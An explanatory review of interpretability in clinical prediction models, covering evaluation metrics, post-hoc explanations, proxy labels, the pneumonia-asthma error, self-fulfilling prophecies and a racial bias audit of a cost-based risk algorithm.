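# Interpretability in medical machine learning when disease understanding is incomplete

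## Interpretability and the gaps in medical knowledge

A clinical prediction model is a formula or computer program that estimates a patient's diagnosis, outcome or risk from recorded data such as age, blood pressure or an X-ray image. Doctors have used simple ones for decades, such as the Framingham risk score for heart disease and FRAX for bone fractures. The *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024), a set of reporting rules for studies of such models, describes the models' main purpose as supporting decisions, such as whether to order more tests or start a treatment. Many newer models come from machine learning, in which a program works out the formula from many past cases. The resulting formula may contain millions of numbers, and nobody can read it the way a doctor reads a score sheet. Interpretability is the degree to which a person can understand how a model reaches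 its outputs.

Researchers disagree about how interpretable medical models should be. The question is hardest for diseases that doctors only partly understand, because people judge a model's reasons by what they already know.

In *Number of Publications on New Clinical Prediction Models*, Arshi, Wynants and colleagues (2025) used a random sample of medical publications to estimate that nearly 250,000 articles presenting new clinical prediction models had appeared by 2024. They examined 109 articles whose models used regression, a traditional statistical method that usually yields a readable equation. Only 37 presented the final model, so outsiders could not read the models in the other 72.

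### How developers train and score a model

Developers start with a table of past patients. Each row holds the predictors (the facts available when the estimate is due) and a label, the recorded answer that the model should predict, such as "died within 30 days". A training program then adjusts the numbers inside the model to bring its estimates as close to the labels as it can. Developers then test the model on patients whom they kept out of training, to see whether it works for other people. External validation is a stricter test on patients from a place or study that supplied none of the training data. Of the 109 articles that Arshi and colleagues examined, 14 reported external validation.

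The most common score is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that the model scores a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it. For example, suppose a model puts the risk of pneumonia at 80% and 30% for two patients who have it, and at 50%, 20% and 10% for three who don't. There are six ways to pair a patient who has pneumonia with one who doesn't. The model orders five of these pairs correctly, but it wrongly ranks the pneumonia patient at 30% below the patient without pneumonia at 50%. The AUROC is therefore 5/6, or about 0.83. Random guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect ordering would give 1.

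Because AUROC depends only on how a model ranks patients by risk, a model can have a high AUROC and still give dangerous advice. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, illustrate this with ADNEX, a model that estimates before surgery whether an ovarian tumour is malignant. In 894 women, 434 of whom had a malignant tumour, ADNEX reached an AUROC of 0.91. Guidance often sets the threshold for more extensive surgery at a 10% risk. If every estimate were divided by 100, the AUROC would still be 0.91, but no woman would reach the threshold. Van Calster and colleagues therefore also ask for a calibration check, which tests whether about 20% of the patients with an estimated risk of 20% have the disease. They reject the idea that any particular AUROC makes a model useful, because AUROC doesn't account for how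 much worse it is to miss a cancer than to operate needlessly.

AUROC and calibration both compare a model's estimates with the labels. If the labels are wrong, or record something other than what doctors care about, a model can score well on both, and the scores will not show the problem.

### Reading a model and explaining it afterwards

An inherently interpretable model is one whose workings a person can read directly, such as a short list of rules or a sum of curves that each show how risk changes with a single variable. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives a sample rule for heart disease that a doctor can read and dispute. The rule adds 1.2 to the risk score if the patient is over 60, has no chest pain and shows a flat line in one segment of the heart tracing during exercise.

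An opaque model, such as a large neural network, offers nothing comparable, so researchers use a second method to explain its output afterwards. This is called a post-hoc explanation. The method SHAP divides the difference between one patient's estimate and the average estimate among the predictors. If the average risk is 10% and this patient's is 15%, SHAP might attribute two percentage points to age and four to blood pressure, and subtract one for current medication. LIME, another popular method, makes many slightly altered copies of the patient's data, runs the model on each, and fits a simple formula to the outputs.

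These accounts can give different reasons for the same prediction. Padmanabhan and colleagues ran both methods on the same heart-disease model for a patient whose estimated risk was low. With SHAP, the biggest downward contribution came from the type of chest pain (−0.15). With LIME, chest pain type contributed almost nothing (−0.02), and the main reason was that exercise brought on no pain (−0.13). For images, the usual post-hoc explanation is a heat map of the regions that influenced the output. Ordish and Hall (2019), in *Why explainable machine learning matters for health*, point out that such a map shows which part of the image was relevant but not what the model did with it. Bektaş and Gönen (2025), in *Machine Learning for Medicine Must Be Interpretable, Shareable, Reproducible and Accountable*, conclude from weaknesses like these that developers should build medical models to be interpretable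 from the start.

A readable form does not guarantee understanding, though. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, observes that a long enough rule list is harder to follow than a compact neural network. He also notes that in a simple formula for the risk of flu, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative, depending on whether the formula also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. People in those groups are both more likely to get vaccinated and more likely to fall ill, so a reader who took the weight as the effect of the vaccine could wrongly conclude that vaccination raises the risk of flu.

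Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, distinguish global interpretability, which means understanding a whole model, from local interpretability, which means understanding one prediction. They suggest that looking for bias or scientific insight requires the global kind, while justifying a single decision requires the local kind. The time available also varies, from minutes at most for a doctor at the bedside to perhaps days for a scientist studying a model.

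### The argument from incompleteness

Doshi-Velez and Kim also tried to say when interpretability is worth having. They observe that people want more from a system than accuracy, such as safety and fairness, and that nobody can fully quantify these wishes. But developers and testers can only train and score a model against a goal that someone has written down. If the written problem leaves out something important, a good test result does not show that the system is acceptable. Doshi-Velez and Kim call this condition incompleteness. They argue that an explanation is one way to make the effects of the omission visible to a person, who may then notice what the specification missed.

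Doshi-Velez and Kim say a system needs no explanation if its mistakes have no serious consequences, or if people have studied the problem and tested it in practice so well that they trust the result. Aircraft collision avoidance is one of their examples.

Doshi-Velez and Kim distinguish incompleteness from uncertainty. An estimate of a missile's position is uncertain, but engineers can calculate how uncertain it is. Ordish and Hall, who applied the argument to health care, give false positive rates and confidence intervals as the medical equivalent. More data usually reduces this kind of uncertainty, but it does not resolve incompleteness. If a model is trained to predict the wrong label, adding patients only makes its estimate of that label more precise.

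Doshi-Velez and Kim list five situations in which incompleteness arises:

- In scientific work the goal is knowledge, and nobody has a complete formula for what counts as knowledge.
- With safety, testers cannot list every circumstance in which a complex system might fail.
- With ethics, a notion such as fairness may be too abstract to encode, or a bias may come to light that no one thought to guard against.
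- Two well-defined aims, such as privacy and accuracy, may conflict in ways that people can only resolve case by case.
- Objectives may be mismatched, so that the system optimises a stand-in for the real goal.

Their example of mismatched objectives is a clinical system that optimises cholesterol control without considering whether patients will stick to the treatment. Suppose the system recommends whichever drug lowers cholesterol most in people who take it every day. If that drug also causes muscle pain, many patients will stop taking it, and a weaker drug with fewer side effects would have served them better. Testing the system against its objective would not reveal the problem, because the objective doesn't include adherence. Someone who could see what the system had considered might ask why adherence was missing.

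Lipton had made a closely related point a year earlier. Standard scores are computed only from the predictions and the recorded answers, so Lipton infers that people who still ask for an interpretation after seeing a good score must want something the score does not capture. Medical researchers may want to find causes, as with smoking and cancer, but a model is trained only to make few errors, which it can do by using associations that are not causal. The setting may also change once doctors act on the predictions. Lipton's example is a pneumonia model that treated asthma as a sign of low risk.

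Parts of this argument are open to doubt. Ordish and Hall imagine a model that is fully specified and always right, yet opaque, and suggest that its users may still owe the patient an explanation on grounds of rights or fairness. If so, incompleteness is not the only reason to demand explanations. A more serious weakness, at least for medicine, is in the last step, since a problem can have a gap that an explanation doesn't reveal. The omission in the cholesterol case is easy to spot because every doctor knows that patients stop taking pills. Doshi-Velez and Kim claim only that explanation is one of several ways to deal with incompleteness, and Lipton mentions writing better training objectives as another.

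### Three gaps in medical knowledge

"Incompleteness" covers several different problems in medicine, and it helps to keep three of them apart.

Sometimes doctors can recognise a disease but do not know its mechanism, so they cannot explain what produces it or why a certain sign goes with it. The label may still be sound. For example, there is no dispute about whether a patient died within a month, so testers can measure how well a model predicts it. But they cannot tell from the score whether the prediction will hold once treatment changes. Some doctors see no special problem here, since medicine has long used drugs that work for unknown reasons.

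For other diseases, such as sepsis, experts disagree about which patients have the condition, so a developer has to pick a definition before training can begin. The AUROC then measures agreement with that definition. Developers also have to choose definitions for more familiar conditions. *Ethical Machine Learning in Health Care* (2020) points out that a developer could define cardiovascular disease by certain phrases in doctors' notes. Women can have different heart attack symptoms from men and receive care later as a result, so labels from those notes may be skewed by sex.

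The remaining gap arises when everyone agrees on what matters but the records contain something else, which then serves as a proxy label. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses Y* for what decision-makers care about, such as medical need, and Y for what the data hold in its place, such as the cost of care. The two can differ for mundane reasons. Hospitals enter diagnosis codes for billing. *Predicting with Proxies* (2018) points out that a diagnosis reaches the record only if the patient visits a provider, so an untreated person can look like a healthy one.

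Doctors' decisions also shape the data. Test results exist only for patients whom doctors chose to test, a problem that researchers call selective labels. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) studies this problem in models that use heart tracings to predict acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart. Doctors decide whom to test based partly on the tracing and partly on other clinical information that the model never receives. If developers train and evaluate a model only on tested patients, its score may poorly predict how well it will do among everyone who arrives with chest pain.

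Label bias is a mismatch between the recorded label and the intended one that differs between groups of patients. *More Data Can Lead Us Astray* (2022) argues that its presence "cannot be determined on the basis of data alone", because the bias exists only relative to what someone meant to predict. Bad proxies in general also seem impossible to detect from the data alone.

The distinction matters because these gaps have different remedies. Experiments can uncover a mechanism. Setting a disease boundary requires some agreement among clinicians, which inspecting a model cannot provide. Replacing a bad proxy requires different records. Many diseases have more than one of these gaps.

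### Checking a model and learning from it

People look inside medical models to check whether the model relies on sound reasons, or in the hope of learning something about the disease. According to Bektaş and Gönen, an interpretable model lets researchers verify that its reasoning agrees with medical knowledge, or find something new, such as a group of genes linked to poor survival.

The more familiar use of interpretability is to check a model, usually for shortcuts, which are patterns that predict the label in the training data for reasons unrelated to the disease. *Interpretability-Guided Auditing for Clinical Language Models for Discharge Prediction* (2026) reports that researchers mostly do this after training, to diagnose what went wrong, and rarely use what they find to control training itself.

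To learn about a disease from a model, researchers need to find patterns that are true of the body as well as present in the model. *From Observation to Insight* (Posner, Lei and Schölkopf, 2026) raises the concern that interpretability research interprets "the *model*, not the *world*". The evidence it reviews is mixed. In protein models, researchers have found internal features that match binding sites and structural motifs. In single-cell models, the internal patterns reflected which genes tend to be active together, but not which genes control which. In physics, models predicted the paths of planets accurately without having learned Newton's laws. A disease model could likewise make accurate predictions without representing the disease's mechanism, and interpreting that model would not reveal the mechanism.

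Other examples are more hopeful. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) cites work by the company Goodfire, which found biologically relevant structure inside Evo 2, a model of genomes. But at least in the protein case, biologists already had names for the features that researchers identified. That is good evidence that the method can find real biology, but weaker evidence that anyone would recognise a feature biologists had not yet described.

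### Telling an error from a discovery

When a disease is poorly understood, checking a model can conflict with learning from it. If the model relies on a feature that no textbook mentions, someone checking it would suspect a shortcut, while someone hoping to learn from it would see a possible discovery. Doctors could object to the pneumonia model because they already knew that asthma is dangerous. When nobody knows what causes a disease, they may have no such fact to check the model against.

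An experiment by Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, gives some idea of how much prior knowledge matters. They planted shortcuts, in one case by adding a hospital tag to the hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty, so that a model for estimating bone age came to depend on the tag. They then tried three types of post-hoc explanation. Some of the methods revealed the dependence when the investigator knew about the tag and tested images that contained it, but none did so reliably when the investigator did not know what to look for. Some heat maps also indicated a planted signal in models that did not use it.

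Adebayo and colleagues then tested 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. Participants who were not warned of a possible shortcut could not detect it with any of the explanations. For those who were warned, only one method helped, and only when the shortcut was visible in the image. The participants were judging a model that sorts dog breeds, so the study is not direct evidence about doctors. But they had the advantage of knowing that a stripe across a photograph has nothing to do with a dog's breed. The researchers write that "domain expertise is ultimately required for adjudicating that a signal is spurious," and doctors may lack that expertise when a disease is poorly understood.

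Some ways of grading explanations have the same problem. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* describes benchmarks that rate an explanation by how well it matches concepts that experts already use, such as an established clinical score. This is sensible if the aim is to help a doctor follow the model, but an explanation that correctly pointed to an unknown cause of disease would rate poorly.

The heart-disease model that Padmanabhan and colleagues used is a small example of this difficulty. It predicted a substantially higher risk for patients without chest pain than for patients with typical angina, the pain that doctors associate with reduced blood flow to the heart. The model was a demonstration, and its developers warn against drawing clinical conclusions from it. Even though the pattern is easy to see, its cause is unclear. The pattern might reflect something real about heart disease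 that causes no pain. Or it might reflect how patients were selected, if doctors sent pain-free patients for investigation only when something else already looked wrong. Researchers would need to know why each patient was tested to tell which explanation is right.

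## Pneumonia risk and the asthma error

The pneumonia model in Lipton's example came from a project at the University of Pittsburgh in the 1990s. Hospital care for pneumonia is expensive, and patients with mild cases are usually more comfortable at home. The researchers wanted a model to help doctors decide which patients could safely be treated at home.

*An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight methods for predicting which pneumonia patients would die. The researchers had the records of 14,199 adults treated for pneumonia at 78 American hospitals in 1987 and 1988, about 11% of whom died. Each record held 46 features, including age, other illnesses, vital signs, blood tests and X-ray findings. The researchers trained the models on 9,847 patients and used each model to identify the patients at lowest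 risk among the other 4,352. When a model selected about 30% of this second group as lowest risk, fewer than 1.5% of those selected had died. The eight models' error rates were within one percentage point of each other.

One of the eight was a rule learner, a program that searches the records for rules such as "if the patient is under 23 and has enough oxygen in the blood, the risk is low". *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) reports that the most accurate set of rules was correct for about 90% of the test patients. But it classed 99% of them as low-risk, and almost a tenth of those died. The project's doctors wanted a death rate of about 1% in the low-risk group, so the researchers made the program count a missed death as 30 times worse than a false alarm. The new rules classed 1,521 patients as low-risk,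 of whom 15 died.

The program also produced a rule that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) gave the best-known account of the rule two decades later. Rich Caruana had worked on the original project. According to the paper, the pattern in the data was real. Doctors usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients. None of the 46 features recorded treatment, so the program could not distinguish patients who had been safe all along from those whom intensive care had saved. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to admit might have sent home people who badly needed hospital care.

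The team could delete the rule. They were more worried about the neural networks, which were the most accurate models but which nobody could read. The networks had presumably learned the same pattern from the same records. The researchers knew several ways to correct the asthma error in a network, such as retraining it without the asthma patients, but they did not know what other errors it might contain. Caruana and colleagues point out that if pregnant women also received especially aggressive care, a network might have learned that pregnancy protects against pneumonia. The team decided to use only models they could read, such as logistic regression, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. Its weight for asthma was also wrong, but they could see it and change it.

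Caruana and colleagues report that on one dataset the neural network had an AUROC of 0.86 and logistic regression 0.77. These figures match the results in *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005), which used a second, smaller dataset of 2,287 patients to predict death, severe complications or certain emergency admissions to intensive care. The full results make the accuracy lost by choosing an interpretable model look smaller. Logistic regression scored 0.83 when trained on 1,200 patients and dropped to 0.77 only when trained on all 1,601 training patients, possibly because of how its variables were selected. A set of 35 readable rules scored 0.85, which was not significantly worse than the network. On the larger dataset of 14,199 patients, the network's lead over logistic regression was only about 0.02.

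### Risk with and without treatment

The asthma rule was correct for patients who received the usual care, but doctors deciding whom to send home needed to know what would happen to patients without that care.

van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, use a notation that keeps the two apart. Let X stand for a patient's recorded features, and let Y be 1 if the patient dies and 0 otherwise. Y¹ is the outcome if the patient gets the treatment, and Y⁰ is the outcome if not. A model trained on past records estimates P(Y = 1 | X), the risk of death for such patients under whatever care doctors gave them. A decision about treatment depends on P(Y⁰ = 1 | X) and P(Y¹ = 1 | X), the risks without and with treatment.

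Suppose that doctors treated a fraction π(X) of the patients with features X, and that nothing else about those patients affected the choice. Then:

P(Y = 1 | X) = π(X) · P(Y¹ = 1 | X) + (1 − π(X)) · P(Y⁰ = 1 | X)

If doctors treat nearly everyone in a group, the recorded risk is close to the risk with treatment, and the data contain little information about what would happen without treatment.

Here is an invented example, in which a hospital either gives pneumonia patients intensive care or sends them home:

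| | With asthma | Without asthma |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of death at home | 25% | 12% |
| Risk of death with intensive care | 5% | 4% |
| Share who receive intensive care | 95% | 25% |
| Recorded risk under usual care | 6% | 10% |

For the asthma group, the recorded risk is 0.95 × 5% + 0.05 × 25% = 6%. A model trained on these records would correctly estimate that patients with asthma die less often, although their risk at home is twice as high. Now suppose the hospital has 1,000 patients with asthma and 1,000 without, and reserves intensive care for the group with the higher predicted risk. Deaths fall from 100 to 40 among patients without asthma but rise from 60 to 250 among those with it, so total deaths rise from 160 to 290.

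Testing the model on old records would not reveal this danger, because those records only show what happened under the old care. In the 2005 study, the neural network recommended home treatment for 394 of the 686 test patients, five of whom (1.3%) had a dire outcome. Doctors had treated only 280 at home, also with five dire outcomes. Cooper and colleagues estimated that following the network's advice in American emergency departments could save nearly $1.5 billion a year. But 132 of the 394 patients had been treated in hospital, and the researchers acknowledged that they had to assume these patients would have done equally well at home. If hospital care had saved one of them, the test would still have counted the advice to send that patient home as correct.

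The 1997 study needed an even stronger assumption, since all of its 14,199 patients had been in hospital. Cooper and colleagues thought the ideal data would come from a trial that randomly assigned patients to home or hospital, but they rejected such a trial as unethical because it would have kept some severely ill people at home.

### Harmful models that keep a good score

In the invented example, anyone who rechecked the model after the change would notice a problem, because the patients it rated safer would now be dying more often and its AUROC would fall from 0.57 to 0.29. But van Amsterdam and colleagues show that a harmful model can also keep or even improve its AUROC, and they call such a model a harmful self-fulfilling prophecy.

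Their main example concerns radiotherapy for people with end-stage cancer. The treatment has side effects, so a medical centre decides to offer it only to patients who are likely to live long enough to benefit. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing. Patients with fast-growing tumours usually die sooner, so the centre stops giving them radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre is withholding it from the patients it was helping.

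Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of patients with slow-growing tumours survive six months with or without radiotherapy. Among patients with fast-growing tumours, 40% survive with radiotherapy and 20% without. After the change, patients with fast-growing tumours no longer receive radiotherapy, so the gap in survival between the two groups widens from 20 to 40 percentage points. If the groups are equally large, the model's AUROC rises from 0.60 to 0.71, but only because more patients die.

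Reading this model would not help much. It contains one fact, that patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, and any cancer doctor would agree with it. The asthma rule looked wrong because it contradicted medical knowledge, whereas the harm here comes from a fact about treatment that the model does not contain.

*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (2025) describes a similar danger with ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. Suppose a hospital denies ECMO to patients whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%, and the model predicts this for people with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant. Without ECMO, their survival may get worse, which seems to confirm the prediction. If ECMO later improves enough to save these patients, nobody will find out, because they don't receive it.

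The theorems of van Amsterdam and colleagues cover a deliberately simple case in which the model uses one yes-or-no feature and doctors treated either everyone or no one before the model's introduction. They do not cover the asthma case, because doctors were already treating patients with asthma differently. If treatment helps both groups defined by the feature and the new policy reserves it for patients with good prospects, the AUROC cannot fall. If doctors used to treat everyone, the policy also harms the patients who lose the treatment. In simulations, the same combination of harm and a good score appeared without unusually large treatment effects, and also when treatment helped some patients and hurt others.

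Calibration is not a safeguard either. In the same setting, van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it, then either patients received the same treatment as before, or the change in treatment made no difference to those whose care changed. A model that helps doctors prevent deaths should therefore start to overestimate the risk of death.

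They think the best test is to give the model to randomly chosen clinicians and compare their patients' outcomes with those of patients whose clinicians don't have it. Cooper and colleagues proposed much the same in 1997. This is more acceptable than randomly assigning patients to home or hospital, since a doctor can still overrule the model. The 2005 study cites a controlled trial with 1,743 pneumonia patients, in which giving clinicians a model's mortality predictions reduced the use of hospital resources without harming patients. That result is much stronger evidence than an AUROC, and the trial did not depend on anyone understanding the model.

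### A model made of curves

Caruana and colleagues returned to the 14,199 patients because they thought that newer methods could make a model both accurate and readable. They used a generalised additive model, which gives each feature its own curve and adds up the values. If p is the probability of death, the model is:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₄₆(x₄₆)

The left side is the log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds of dying. On the right, β₀ is a baseline, x₁ might be the patient's age, and f₁ is the curve that turns age into a score. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line, but here the curves can take any shape. The training program builds them from many small decision trees that split patients at some value of a feature. It repeats this 100 times on resampled data, and the variation between the results provides error bars.

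On the log-odds scale, a score of 0 means a probability of 50%. A baseline of −2.197 means 10%, because the odds are 1 to 9 and log(1/9) = −2.197. In the pneumonia model, a temperature above 41.5 °C adds at least 1 to the score. Adding exactly 1 to this baseline would raise the risk from 10% to about 23%, since 1 / (1 + e^1.197) ≈ 0.23. Age has a smaller effect. Being 86 adds about 0.35, which would raise a 10% risk to about 14%, and being under 50 subtracts about 0.27, which would lower it to about 8%.

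The effect of one feature can depend on another. In these data, risk generally rises with age, but among patients with cancer it is highest for the youngest. A sum of separate curves cannot represent this, so Caruana and colleagues add terms of the form fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ), which they draw as coloured maps with one feature on each axis. They fit the single curves first and then look for pairs that explain the remaining errors. The final model uses ten of the 1,035 possible pairs.

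"Intelligible Models for HealthCare" compared the models on the pneumonia data and on predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days of leaving. The opaque models, random forests and LogitBoost, each combine many decision trees.

| Model | AUROC, pneumonia deaths | AUROC, 30-day readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Additive model, single curves | 0.854 | 0.780 |
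| Additive model with pairs | 0.858 | 0.783 |
| Random forests | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| LogitBoost | 0.849 | 0.784 |

The additive model with pairs did best on pneumonia and about as well as LogitBoost on readmission. The differences are small, and the comparison leaves out the neural network from the 1990s. Even a model in a readable form can be too large for anyone to study in full. The readmission model was trained on 195,901 patients with 3,956 features and has more than 4,000 terms, so Caruana and colleagues show only the six terms that raised the estimate most for each of three patients.

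The pneumonia model had again learned that asthma lowers risk. This time a doctor could see the error on a graph and correct it by setting the asthma term to zero or redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. Each curve averages zero over the training patients, so removing one does not change their average score.

Knowing what to draw is harder. Setting the term to zero means that asthma makes no difference, which nobody believes. To make it positive, the doctor has to get a number from another source, because too few patients with asthma in the records went without good care to estimate one. Deleting the feature and retraining the model is another option, but Caruana and colleagues warn that removing a feature will change the curves of features correlated with it. Wheezing is also among the 46 features, and its curve might well come to reflect part of the asthma pattern.

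### What doctors could and could not recognise

Doctors caught the asthma error because they already knew better. Other patterns in the same model were harder to judge.

The model also gave lower risk scores to patients with chronic lung disease and to those with a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspected the reason was again that these patients seek help earlier and receive more aggressive care. They recommended investigating further and editing the model if the findings confirmed their suspicion. Researchers on the original project had not noticed either pattern.

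Even the meaning of the chest pain feature is unclear. It seems to be the same item that the 1997 list calls pleuritic chest pain, a sharp pain on breathing that pneumonia itself can cause. If it is, the lower risk might be related to the type of pneumonia, or to how early the pain sends people to a doctor. If the feature instead refers to a long history of heart trouble, the lower risk would need a different explanation, but the curve would look the same.

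The age curve is even stranger, as risk is flat until about 50 and then climbs, with small jumps at 67 and 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that the first jump may reflect retirement, which might change people's activity, their insurance and their willingness to see a doctor early. They are less sure about the second. Doctors might treat patients over 85 differently, perhaps without realising it, or the jump might be an accident of the data, since the error bars are wider at that age. They suggest training the model on another sample to see whether the second jump reappears, but this would only test whether the pattern is stable, and the misleading asthma pattern was stable too.

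Sometimes a reader can spot a problem without knowing much about the disease. The curve for heart rate was oddly flat between 40 and 120 beats per minute, and that stretch turned out to be based on no data, since no patient had a recorded rate in that range. For 91% of patients the value was zero, which stood for "normal or not measured". This was a useful find, though Cooper and colleagues had already explained the coding in a note to their 1997 list of features.

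### Traces of round-number thresholds

A decade later, in *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*, Lengerich, Caruana and two colleagues (2025) looked for the effects of treatment in the data instead of trying to remove them. They reasoned that medical guidelines tend to use round numbers, which have no special significance in the body. If a curve changes abruptly at a round number, the cause is probably a change in what doctors do.

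Suppose untreated risk rises steadily with a blood measurement, and a guideline recommends starting treatment at 100. If doctors follow it strictly, patients at 101 are treated and patients at 99 aren't, so the recorded risk drops suddenly at 100. If they follow it loosely, risk climbs to a peak and then declines more gradually. In both cases, the sicker patients can end up safer than those just below the threshold, who might have benefited from earlier treatment. Lengerich and colleagues simulated eight combinations of treatment effect and adherence, and every oddity that appeared was a sudden jump or a change of direction.

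They then built a test for each. Both start from an additive model made of decision trees, because trees can represent a jump that a smoother curve would hide. To test for a jump, the researchers replace a short piece of the curve f with a straight line, which gives a second curve f̃. They then compare how well the two fit the patients' outcomes:

T = log P(Y | X, f) − log P(Y | X, f̃)

A large positive T means the version with the jump fits better. To test for a change of direction, they record only whether the curve is rising or falling at each point, then use a statistical method to find where it switches. They look for peaks and ignore valleys, since many measurements have a healthy middle range with higher risk on both sides. Refitting the model on 100 resampled datasets shows how certain each result is.

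Lengerich and colleagues applied this approach to the old pneumonia records and to three versions of MIMIC, a database of intensive care at one hospital. The versions contain 24,509, 27,349 and 76,540 hospital stays and together span three decades.

In the pneumonia data, after adjustment for the other features, the odds of death were 20% lower with asthma, 18% lower with chronic lung disease and more than 30% lower with a history of chest pain. These patterns had troubled the earlier researchers. For a patient with a 10% risk, a 20% reduction in the odds lowers the risk to about 8%. This shift is modest but in the wrong direction, and it could decide whether a patient near the admission threshold is admitted.

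Creatinine is a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail. In the newest version of MIMIC, an intensive care dataset, the risk of death was highest at creatinine levels of 3 to 5 mg/dL and fell at higher levels, where kidney function should be worse. Two widely used severity scores have a cut-off at 3.5. The use of continuous dialysis rose sharply at 3 and again at 6, and Lengerich and colleagues suggest that more patients with moderately high creatinine might benefit from it. Sodium had a similar pattern. Patients above 155 mEq/L died less often than patients at 145, the upper end of the healthy range, and doctors gave more water and electrolytes to patients with very high levels.

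Early versions of MIMIC also had jumps in risk at ages 50, 55 and 60. These became smoother in later versions, but a jump at 80 remained in all three versions. Lengerich and colleagues interpret the smoother curves as a sign that care had improved.

The link to treatment is suggestive, but the data are observational. The creatinine peak could have another cause, because people on long-term dialysis often have very high levels. Patients beyond the peak may therefore differ from those at the peak in more than how promptly doctors treated them. Lengerich and colleagues acknowledge that sparse data can produce false jumps, that intensive care may not represent the rest of medicine, and that only prospective studies could establish cause and effect.

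Their method requires less knowledge of a particular disease than the asthma case did, which makes it attractive for diseases that doctors understand poorly. Instead, it assumes that untreated risk changes smoothly and has no peak in the middle. If a disease really did become less dangerous beyond some level of a blood marker, the test would wrongly attribute that biological discovery to treatment. Neither test could have found the asthma error, because a yes-or-no feature has no curve to check for a jump or a peak. The jump near age 86 is also puzzling, since 86 is not a round number. Explaining it would require knowing how doctors treated patients just below and just above that age, which the 46 features do not include.

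## Health costs, knee pain and the choice of what to predict

The pneumonia models had a sound label, but treatment missing from the records misled them. A model can also go wrong because it learns from a proxy label. This happened when a company trained an algorithm to predict health spending and hospitals used it to find the sickest patients. Something similar may have happened for decades, without any algorithm, in how radiologists grade knee arthritis.

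### Equal costs and unequal illness

Many American health systems run care-management programmes, which give patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. The programmes are expensive, so health systems use commercial algorithms to help choose who gets a place. By industry estimates, they apply these algorithms to about 200 million people each year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) audited one of the largest of these algorithms in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*.

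The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients at an academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The algorithm used one year of a patient's insurance claims, including diagnoses, procedures, medications and costs, to produce a risk score for the next year. It did not use race. The hospital automatically put forward patients who scored above the 97th percentile and asked primary care doctors to consider those above the 55th.

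The algorithm was trained to predict total medical spending in the following year, and Black and White patients with similar scores had similar spending. At the median score, spending averaged $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. In the top 5% of scores, it averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients.

Obermeyer and colleagues then compared the same scores with patients' health. They counted each patient's active chronic conditions, such as diabetes or heart failure. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. Blood tests and blood pressure readings also showed that, at a given score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, hypertension, kidney failure and anaemia. These measurements were a useful check because the count of diagnoses may have understated the difference if Black patients had less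 access to care.

If R is the risk score, C the cost and H the number of chronic conditions, the audit found that:

E[C | R, Black] ≈ E[C | R, White]

E[H | R, Black] > E[H | R, White]

Here E[C | R, Black] means the average cost of Black patients with score R. Both lines can be true because Black patients generated less spending than equally ill White patients. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, the difference was $1,801 a year. Suppose each condition leads to $2,500 of care a year for a White patient and $2,000 for a Black patient. A White patient with four conditions and a Black patient with five would both cost $10,000, so a perfect predictor of cost would give them the same score.

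Everyone in the sample had insurance, so lack of coverage cannot explain the difference. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest other causes, including transport, job and childcare demands, distrust of the health system and doctors' biases. They cite a trial in which Black patients accepted more preventive care when researchers randomly assigned them to a Black doctor.

### How much a different label would change

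The study's best-known result is that correcting the bias would raise the share of Black patients among those the hospital automatically put forward from 17.7% to 46.5%. These percentages are not the proportion of all Black patients who would get help.

The 46.5% comes from a simulation. The researchers replaced White patients just above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients from just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This is a good way to show the size of the problem but a poor forecast of what a new algorithm would do, because the simulation used the conditions patients turned out to have, and that information isn't available when a model makes its predictions. The swaps also went in only one direction, so a very sick White patient below the threshold never gained a place.

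A second experiment gives a more realistic figure. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models in the same way on the same patients, changing only the label. The table describes the held-out patients whom each model placed at or above the 97th percentile. "Avoidable costs" are those from emergency visits and hospital stays.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
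|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting chronic conditions instead of total costs nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those selected. All three models looked reasonable on the usual measures of accuracy, so there was little in those measures to show how much the choice of model would change who got a place.

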